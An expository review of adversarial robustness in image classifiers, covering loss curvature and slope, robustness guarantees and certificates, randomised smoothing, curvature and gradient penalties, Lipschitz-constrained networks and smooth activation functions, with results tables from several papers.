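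The adversarially trained network had flatter boundaries, both between pairs of test images and between test images and their adversarial examples. The flattening was stronger close to the images. It was also stronger along directions found by an attack than along random ones, as expected from a penalty on curvature along attack directions. Paiton and colleagues report consistent results across architectures and random seeds. After correcting the formulas that earlier papers had used for boundary curvature, they still agreed with Moosavi-Dezfooli's team that flatter boundaries accompany robustness.

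So shrinking logits cannot be the whole explanation. A smaller slope $\|\nabla F\|$ increases boundary curvature when the Hessian stays the same. If adversarial training reduces the slope at the boundary as it does around the images, the second derivatives must have fallen by a larger factor than the boundary curvature did.

### Why a simple attack becomes nearly as good as a strong one

Adversarial fine-tuning makes a network harder to fool but also makes the best attack easier to find, a result Moosavi-Dezfooli's team called "somewhat paradoxical". The attack is easier to find because the loss has low curvature. When the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the original image still points in a good direction at the edge of the perturbation budget, so recomputing it improves the attack little.

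Their full CIFAR-10 results, at a perturbation budget of four pixel levels, also include two attacks that are stronger than FGSM but weaker than twenty-step PGD. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, L∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

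FGSM caused 62% as many errors as twenty-step PGD before fine-tuning and 90% as many afterwards. DeepFool closed most of the remaining gap, and increasing PGD from seven steps to twenty lowered accuracy by just 0.3 points.

The expansion also predicts that the gap widens with the budget, because the slope term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε². The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a gap of 10.3 points between FGSM and twenty-step PGD at a budget of eight levels, compared with 4.1 points here at four levels. The two networks differ in architecture and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

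Extra attack steps also make little difference in more recent results. You and Lee trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy was 52.99% under ten-step PGD and 51.82% under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, which takes about fifty times as much computation. AutoAttack still lowered accuracy to 48.33%. A nearly linear loss is easy to maximise, but maximising cross-entropy isn't quite the same as changing the prediction. With ten classes, an attack can raise the cross-entropy by spreading probability over several wrong classes without any of them overtaking the right one.

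A small gap between FGSM and PGD is a useful sign of local linearity only when stronger attacks confirm that the network is robust. If the gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, both attacks fail, and the gap is small even if the loss is not locally linear.

### Slopes across training methods

Yang's team measured slope instead of curvature, and did so for several training methods. Their empirical Lipschitz constant is

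$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x_i-x'\|_\infty},$$

where $f$ is the network's vector of outputs and the $x_i$ are test images. For each image they searched for the steepest change with ten steps of a PGD-like procedure. The result is an average over images and, like any searched maximum, may be too low.

The table shows some of their results, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that pushes the model to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images, and β sets the strength of this push. The two penalties train the model directly for smoothness.

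| Training | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,228.5 | 7.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 21.3% | 886.8 | 62.1% |
| Local linearity penalty | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,795.7 | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288.0 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,144.7 | 79.9% |
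| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 200.9 | 82.1% |

Adversarial training reduced the constant by a factor of about 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. On SVHN it fell from 149.8 to 16.5, and on a small MNIST network from 67.3 to 8.8. Search excerpts from a later paper, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), also indicate a reduction on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100.

However, slope is only loosely related to robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty produced almost the same constant as adversarial training but only half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had a constant seven times that of adversarial training, yet its robust accuracy was only 2.4 points lower. On the small MNIST network, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the constant from 7.8 to 2.9, while robust accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7%. A low constant helps only if the correct output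 also exceeds the others by a large enough margin, which the constant doesn't measure.

### Larger images, transformers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and small images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared $\|g\|_1$, the quantity in the slope term of the expansion, across publicly available networks on 10,000 full-size ImageNet validation images. It tested a ResNet-50 and two sizes of Swin, a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches and uses attention to combine information between them.

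| Network | Average $\lVert g\rVert_1$, ordinary | Average $\lVert g\rVert_1$, adversarially trained | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 59.6% |

The gradients of the adversarially trained networks were 53 to 104 times smaller than those of the ordinary networks, so the reduction in slope extends to transformers. Gradient size also varied between images as the expansion suggests. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, it averaged 11.0 for images on which ten-step PGD failed and 75.9 for images on which the attack succeeded. However, the ordinary and robust networks were trained with different recipes, so training on adversarial examples may not account for the entire difference.

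A small gradient does not guarantee robustness. In the ordinary ResNet-50, about 25 of the 10,000 images survived ten-step PGD, and their average gradient norm was only 0.03. But AutoAttack brought the network's accuracy to zero, so those images were not robust. Their gradients were probably too small for PGD to make progress.

These are measurements of slope. For curvature, there appears to be no measurement from 2025 or 2026 that compares the input Hessians of ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks or vision transformers. In 2025, You and Lee reported Hessian eigenvalues for CIFAR-10, but they compared adversarial training methods only with one another. The slope results make lower curvature plausible for larger networks, but they don't establish it, because the loss can have a small gradient at an image and still bend sharply nearby.

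There is even less evidence for language models. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so some training methods instead perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words inside the model. The expansion also applies to embeddings, with the gradient taken with respect to them. But an attacker who replaces a word may move its embedding much further than the perturbations allowed in training, so a loss that is smooth within that range does not necessarily stop the attack.

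*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) addresses this gap with theory. For a simplified model, it derives an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input itself, which falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. The result does not cover the slope or curvature of the loss. I found no measurements of the input Hessian for language models trained this way.

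*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) reports lower "curvature" after adversarial training in both convolutional networks and transformers. Here, curvature refers to the path that a network's internal representation follows as a video plays, not to the shape of the loss. It is the angle between one frame-to-frame change in the representation and the next, averaged over the video. A low average means that the path is nearly straight.

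This angle can be large even when the Hessian is zero, as it is for any linear map. For example, three frames represented by the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) form a path that turns by about 11 degrees at the middle point. A linear map that multiplies the second coordinate by ten moves the points to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the path then turns by 90 degrees.

Harrington and colleagues found that straighter paths went with higher accuracy under attack among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The straightening did not extend to networks that label the regions of an image or predict the next video frame. Their results suggest that adversarial training also makes representations steadier over time, but they do not provide the missing Hessian measurements for transformers.

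## Why does low curvature put adversarial examples further away?

An adversarial example lies where the loss has risen past the level at which the predicted class changes. Its distance from the original image depends on how far the loss must rise, how steep the loss is at that image, and how quickly it steepens along the way. Low curvature means the loss steepens slowly, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation if the loss and gradient at the original image stay the same.

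### A guarantee from slope alone

The simplest guarantee uses only slope. It is the safe distance that CLEVER estimates, the margin divided by its steepest slope nearby, which Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved for any number of classes. If $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$ and $L_j$ is its steepest slope within a distance $R$ of the image, no perturbation shorter than

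$$\min_j \min\Big\{\frac{m_j}{L_j},\; R\Big\}$$

changes the prediction. A larger $R$ raises the cap but may take in steeper slopes, so one picks the $R$ that gives the longest safe distance.

Suppose a network's top logit exceeds the "cat" logit by 1 and the "truck" logit by 2, and these gaps have maximum slopes of 4 and 16, respectively. Changing the prediction to "cat" then takes a perturbation of size at least 1/4 = 0.25, and changing it to "truck" takes at least 2/16 = 0.125. The guaranteed robust radius is therefore 0.125, even though "cat" has the second-highest logit. If the slope limits hold only within 0.1 of the image, the guaranteed radius falls to 0.1.

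Hein and Andriushchenko assumed a differentiable network, and Weng and colleagues extended the result to Lipschitz functions, which include ReLU networks. For a linear classifier, the guarantee equals the true distance. For other classifiers, it helps to use local slopes because an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, and a global Lipschitz constant would reflect only the sharp changes. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local Lipschitz constants were up to eight times smaller than those from global bounds.

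A large margin gives little protection if it can shrink steeply as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots the margin around a CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The other network was designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the gap between any two of its logits can change by at most √2 per unit of distance. Its margin was only 0.34, but that guaranteed a safe distance of about 0.24.

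### What curvature adds

The slope guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes the loss rises at the steepest slope in the ball along the whole perturbation. If the loss has slope $\|g\|$ at the image and curvature at most $\nu$, its slope at distance $s$ is at most $\|g\|+\nu s$. Integrating this bound over a perturbation of length $r$ shows that the loss rises by at most $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$.

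Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this into a theorem for two classes and L2 perturbations, under the assumption that the loss is exactly quadratic around the image. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for a misclassification, which is log 2 minus the current loss. Let $\nu\ge0$ be the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and $r^*$ the shortest perturbation that fools the network. The loss can't rise by $c$ until $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$ reaches $c$, and solving that quadratic for $r$ gives

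$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|=c=1$, the bound is 1 at $\nu=0$, where the loss is a straight line. It falls to 0.73 at $\nu=1$, 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and 0.33 at $\nu=12$. At $\nu=12$, the slope argument would give only 0.25 for the same loss. This example uses $c=1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, but $c$ can't exceed 0.69 with two classes and the log loss.

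The bound assumes the worst case, in which the steepest slope and the greatest curvature point the same way. For an upper bound, the team considered a particular attack, which moves the image along the eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue, in whichever direction the loss rises. The slope along $u$ is $|g\cdot u|$, so this attack succeeds at the distance

$$\frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\right),$$

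and the shortest successful perturbation can't be longer than that.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient lies exactly along $u$. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and $u$ was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. The table shows the upper bound at those two values, again with $\|g\|=c=1$.

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 |
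|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

At a cosine of 0.90 the bounds nearly coincide, so the formula gives almost the exact distance for a quadratic loss. At 0.43 they are far apart when curvature is low but close when it is high, because the gradient hardly matters once curvature causes most of the rise in loss. Both bounds then approach $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$.

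Reducing curvature also can't raise the guaranteed distance above $c/\|g\|$. Lowering $\nu$ from 12 to 1 more than doubles the distance, to 0.73, but removing the remaining curvature only raises it to this limit, which is 1 here. Increasing the guaranteed distance further requires a gentler slope or a lower starting loss.

The theorem concerns L2 distance, while most adversarial training uses L∞ budgets. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 55.4ε, so an L2 distance of 0.5 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to 0.009, or about 2.3 pixel levels. This bound is valid but usually loose, because the worst L2 perturbation rarely changes every value by the same amount.

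### Where the argument falls short

The theorem compares losses that have different curvature but the same gradient and the same $c$. Training changes all three. If it halved the curvature from 4 to 2 but doubled the gradient from 1 to 2, the lower bound would fall from 0.5 to 0.41. In practice, adversarial training also tends to reduce the gradient, which increases the distance, but it can raise the loss on clean images, so the loss needs to rise less before an image is misclassified. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how much of a trained network's robustness comes from its curvature.

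A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes the loss stays quadratic up to the decision boundary. As shown earlier, this assumption fails for a confident network, because the softmax makes its loss nearly flat at the image. If a two-class margin of 7 falls by 10 per unit of distance along one direction only, the network changes its answer at a distance of 0.7, but the formula gives a supposed lower bound of 3.8.

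Measuring curvature over a finite step catches some of this bending, but it only estimates the bending along selected directions and doesn't bound it for every perturbation an attacker could use. The theorem explains well why lower curvature should help, but it doesn't provide a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation of a given size can change a particular prediction.

Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may resist every attack within the budget without anyone being able to prove it. A linear classifier with tiny margins has very little robustness, yet its safe distances can be proven exactly.

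### Certificates from bounded curvature

The lower bound is guaranteed if the curvature never exceeds $\nu$ anywhere between the image and the boundary. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived limits on the curvature that hold over the whole input space. They used the gap $f$ between two logits instead of the loss, which avoids the softmax problem in the last example.

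Suppose every eigenvalue of the Hessian of $f$ lies between $-K$ and $K$, at every possible input. To find the closest point $x'$ at which $f=0$, Singla and Feizi minimise

$$\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2+\eta f(x')$$

for a fixed number $\eta$. The squared distance contributes 1 to every eigenvalue of this expression's Hessian, and $\eta f$ can subtract at most $|\eta|K$. If $|\eta|\le 1/K$, the expression is therefore convex, and ordinary descent finds its global minimum.

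That minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary, because at the closest boundary point $f$ is zero and only the distance term remains. Each permitted $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound, and the method uses the largest one. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest point where the two logits are equal.

Finding a small enough $K$ is difficult. For a two-layer network, the Hessian of $f$ depends on the input only through the second derivative of the activation function, so a limit on that derivative gives a fairly tight $K$. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi combine the norms of the layers' weight matrices. The resulting $K$ is valid but gets looser with depth, because the layers rarely all stretch the same perturbation as much as they can. A looser $K$ reduces the distance that can be certified. With slope and gap both equal to 1, $K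 = 4$ certifies a distance of 0.5, but $K = 4{,}000$ certifies only 0.022.

The method also needs differentiable activations such as the sigmoid, although Singla and Feizi give a separate construction for two-layer ReLU networks.

They tested the method on small, fully connected sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. With ordinary training, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 54.17% for two layers and 0% for three or four. Adding a small penalty on $K$ during training raised these figures to 83.53%, 88.33% and 89.61%, respectively, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the four-layer network, the average certified distance rose from 0.005 to 1.05.

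By default, however, Singla and Feizi computed certificates on 150 randomly chosen images and only against the class with the second-highest logit. As the "cat" and "truck" example showed, that class may not be the nearest one, so a full guarantee would require checking all the other classes.

Adversarial training can't replace the curvature penalty for certification. Networks that Singla and Feizi trained against PGD without the penalty still had high curvature. This is consistent with the lower curvature profiles reported earlier, because those averaged the curvature of the loss over test images, whereas a certificate depends on the largest curvature an attacker could encounter. A certificate also has to limit curvature with respect to the input. One published certificate that relied on flatness with respect to the weights turned out to be invalid.

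### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from any base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, labels each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common label.

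If the base classifier gives the winning label with probability $p$ and there are two classes, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For $p=0.9$ that number is 1.28, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.32. With more classes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common labels.

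In the proof, the most fragile base classifier that returns the winning label with probability $p$ around the original image is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. When the image moves by $\delta$, this classifier's probability of returning the winning label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 lowers it from 0.9 to about 0.68, and one of length 0.32 lowers it to one half. Because the base classifier could be this linear one, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

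Averaging works because it smooths the classifier in the mathematical sense. If a base classifier has a single input and its output jumps from 0 to 1, its slope at the jump is infinite. Averaging with σ = 0.25 reduces the slope to at most 1.6 and keeps the second derivative to at most 3.9. More generally, Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is then a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee. Singla and Feizi also proved that smoothing limits curvature.

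The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network used by itself. The probability $p$ must also be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the number of samples limits the radius. Suppose all the noisy copies receive the same label, and we want 99.9% confidence. With 100 copies, we can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.95.

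More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen's team certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. At a radius of 3.0, with σ = 1, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy was only 44%.

### What researchers can certify now

Much recent work goes back to limiting the slope by building networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that each robustness certificate takes a single forward pass. These networks usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 1 at any depth, so the bound doesn't get looser as layers are added, as it does in ordinary deep networks.

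In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-based networks. The table shows results for their largest models on three smaller datasets. They trained the CIFAR models with additional images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
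|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On full ImageNet, their two-billion-parameter network had 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Larger models did better, which fits theoretical arguments that a smooth and accurate classifier needs many parameters. The smoothed classifier from 2019 still certified more images at radius 1, but its guarantee is probabilistic and it needs far more computation per image, which Hu and colleagues put at thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes.

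These radii are small by the standards of adversarial training. The largest in the table is below the usual L2 attack budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every L∞ perturbation of 8/255. Brau and colleagues cite 74% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, from adversarial training with 300 million generated images, but that accuracy is not certified. They also know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

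A robustness certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, if the software that computes it has errors. For example, power iteration approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that exploited such flaws in one published certifier. The certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but the auditors found adversarial examples within that distance.

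## Can a network be made robust by training it to be smooth?

Adversarial training makes networks both smoother around their inputs and more robust, but the smoothness may not cause the robustness, since both could result from training on attacked images. A more direct test is to penalise roughness while training on ordinary images, and then attack the network. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the smoothed networks reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones.

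### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a method called CURE (curvature regularisation). Ideally they would have penalised the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, but estimating that sum takes many backward passes per image. They instead penalised curvature along a single direction related to the gradient, because most of the curvature is in a few directions and the gradient lies partly along them.

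1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the original image $x$.
2. Take the sign of each entry and rescale to length one, which gives the direction $z=\mathrm{sign}(g)/\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|$.
3. Move the image a distance $h$ along $z$ and compute the gradient again.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the change in the gradient:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2.$$

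For example, if the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (3, −1.5), the squared length of the difference is 1.25. With λ = 4, the penalty adds 5 to the loss. A proper curvature estimate would also divide by $h^2$, but that constant can be included in λ.

The team fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 passes through the data, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five and then keeping it fixed. The penalty needs two backward passes per step, compared with about ten for a strong training attack.

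A steep straight line costs nothing under this penalty, so it may seem odd that the method helps. It can work because cross-entropy is never negative. If the loss is exactly linear throughout the budget and a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by some amount, then $-\delta$ lowers it by the same amount. The loss can't fall by more than its value at the image, so it can't rise by more than that either. Allowing for a local linearity error $\gamma$, the same argument gives

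$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;2\,\ell(x)+2\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

If a two-class network has a loss of 0.1 at an image and $\gamma$ is also 0.1, the loss stays below 0.4 within the budget, so the prediction can't change. (The earlier example of a loss that starts at 0.1 and rises by 100 per unit can be straight on one side of the image only. In the other direction it would reach zero after 0.001, so it has to bend there.)

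A network is therefore robust if its loss is low and the loss surface is nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget. CURE encourages this near-linearity but doesn't guarantee it, because it compares gradients at only two points.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results under twenty-step PGD with a budget of eight pixel levels.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
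|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty raised robust accuracy from zero to within 7.4 points of adversarial training on the smaller network and 4.4 points on the larger one. It also lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points, even though training used no attacked images. On SVHN, with a budget of 12 levels, CURE reached 28.4% under ten-step PGD, compared with the 33% that another group had reported for adversarial training. The WideResNet figures for adversarial training also match those that Mądry's group had published, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the training method.

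Gradient masking could have produced the same numbers, so the team tried stronger and different attacks on the WideResNet. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 40 or 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also ran SPSA, which estimates a direction from the loss at randomly shifted inputs instead of using the network's gradients. If masking had weakened PGD, SPSA should have found more adversarial examples, but it found fewer, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. On most of 1,000 test images, the two attacks had a similar effect on the logits. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they predate AutoAttack, which lowered almost every published figure that Croce and Hein checked, so 41.4% is probably somewhat too high.

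Moosavi-Dezfooli's team suggested that the remaining gap may exist because adversarial training controls higher-order changes in the loss that a second-order penalty misses, or because they chose λ and $h$ poorly. The first explanation fits their finding that CURE and adversarial fine-tuning produced very similar curvature profiles. If the curvature is about the same and the robustness isn't, something else must differ. That could be the higher-order changes, but it could also be the slope or the loss on clean images, since neither appears in a curvature profile.

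The team concluded that lower curvature helps cause the robustness of adversarially trained networks and isn't just a by-product of the training. CURE supports most of that claim, because it never trains the network to classify attacked images. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of lower curvature from that of using attacked images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the final step is about seven pixel levels, which makes $x+hz$ nearly an FGSM example. CURE then uses attacked inputs in training, though it doesn't train the network to minimize the classification loss on them.

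### Penalties on slope, linearity and output changes

A simpler method, the input-gradient penalty, adds the size of the loss gradient at the original image to the training loss. This discourages steepness but not curvature, so the loss can be flat at the image and rise sharply a few pixel levels away. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that such penalties had either failed to give much robustness on complex datasets or had not been thoroughly tested. In the later comparison by Yang's team, such a penalty gave half the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

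The penalty did much better on modern networks. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported about 52% robust accuracy for a Swin transformer trained with a gradient penalty on ordinary images, against 56% for adversarial training. They found that the method depends heavily on smooth activation functions, which Swin has and older ReLU networks lack. This makes sense because a gradient measured at one point describes the surrounding region better when the network has no kinks. The Swin result is also better evidence than CURE that smoothness can produce robustness by itself, since the gradient penalty never evaluates the network on a shifted image.

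Qin and colleagues instead penalised the local linearity error. For each training image, their method uses a few PGD steps to search for the perturbation with the largest error, then penalises that error and the slope in the same direction. The network doesn't train on the loss at a worst-case input. A nearly linear loss needs fewer search steps, so their training was faster than adversarial training, and it matched adversarial training's best results on CIFAR-10 at the time. When Yang's team tried a local linearity penalty on the same dataset, it did barely better than their gradient penalty, so the result seems to depend a lot on the implementation. ELLE, a more recent version that avoids much of the computation, reached 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in You and Lee's CIFAR-10 experiments, compared with 48.3% for ten-step adversarial training.

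TRADES penalises changes in the network's output. Its objective is

$$\ell(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 6 the objective is 1.46. Adversarial training would use only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.51.

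The KL term ignores the label, so it doesn't penalize a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere. Only the clean loss pushes the network towards the right answer. TRADES therefore separates accuracy from smoothness more explicitly than adversarial training does, but it still runs a multi-step attack on every image. With a ResNet-18, You and Lee measured 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES, 1.8 points above ordinary adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Training took 3.5 hours instead of 2.3. According to the review *Auto-ART* (2026), some TRADES settings can lead to gradient masking, which makes a network seem more robust than it is.

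### Building the limit into the network

A penalty discourages roughness at the training images, whereas a constrained network can't exceed its Lipschitz limit anywhere. Hu and colleagues enforce the limit by keeping each weight matrix orthogonal, a property that an ordinary gradient update would break. Their optimiser therefore multiplies the matrix $X$ by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, one whose transpose is $-A$. Such an exponential is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions,

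$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $a$.

Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training updates are small, so $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ is usually close enough. For $a=0.01$, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in a billion. These errors build up over many updates, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

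The constraint also limits how the network can combine neighbouring pixels. Hu's team proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. They therefore shift some channels by one position and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

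This design gives certificates without any search for adversarial examples, but the certified accuracies are well below the best accuracies measured under attack. A CIFAR-10 network of this design has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an L2 radius of 0.42. *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), reports an average accuracy of 76.4% under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5 for 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The true gap in robustness is probably smaller, because a certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit.

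| Method | What it penalises or limits | Does training search for a worst-case point? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The loss at an attacked image | Yes |
| Gradient penalty | The slope of the loss at the original image | No |
| CURE | The change in the loss gradient over one step | No, it moves once in a fixed direction |
| Local linearity penalty | The largest departure from a straight line, and the slope | Yes, for the worst bend |
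| TRADES | The largest change in class probabilities | Yes |
| Lipschitz-constrained network | The slope of the logits at every input | No |

### Smoother activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit in a network applies to its input. The ReLU activation has a corner at zero, so replacing it with a smooth curve is an obvious way to smooth the whole network. Xie and colleagues tried this in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020). *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) reports that Xie and colleagues found smooth activations can make adversarially trained networks more robust than ReLUs do, and attributed this to better gradients when generating the training attacks.

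Yu and colleagues then asked how smooth the activation should be. They used three families of curves, each with a sharpness setting α. The second derivative peaks at α/4 for the softplus, $\tfrac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$, at α/2 for Swish, $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, and at α for a more elaborate third curve. All three approach the ReLU as α grows.

They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each value of α from 1 to 50 and tested it with AutoAttack. The three families gave quite different robust accuracies at the same α, but nearly the same accuracies at the same peak second derivative, up to a peak of about 15. Robustness was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. The same range was best for a WideResNet, for two other adversarial training methods, and on CIFAR-100. The table compares the tuned curves with common activations, all trained with the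 same method.

| Activation | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| Third family, α = 7 | 7 | 86.1% | 54.5% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |

These results suggest that smoother is not always better. Making Swish 14 times sharper raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points, and ReLU did better than two of the smooth activations. But the peak second derivative doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness. ELU has a higher peak than standard Swish and is closer to the preferred range, yet its robust accuracy is five points lower. Yu's team ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little, but the pattern repeats across enough settings to be credible.

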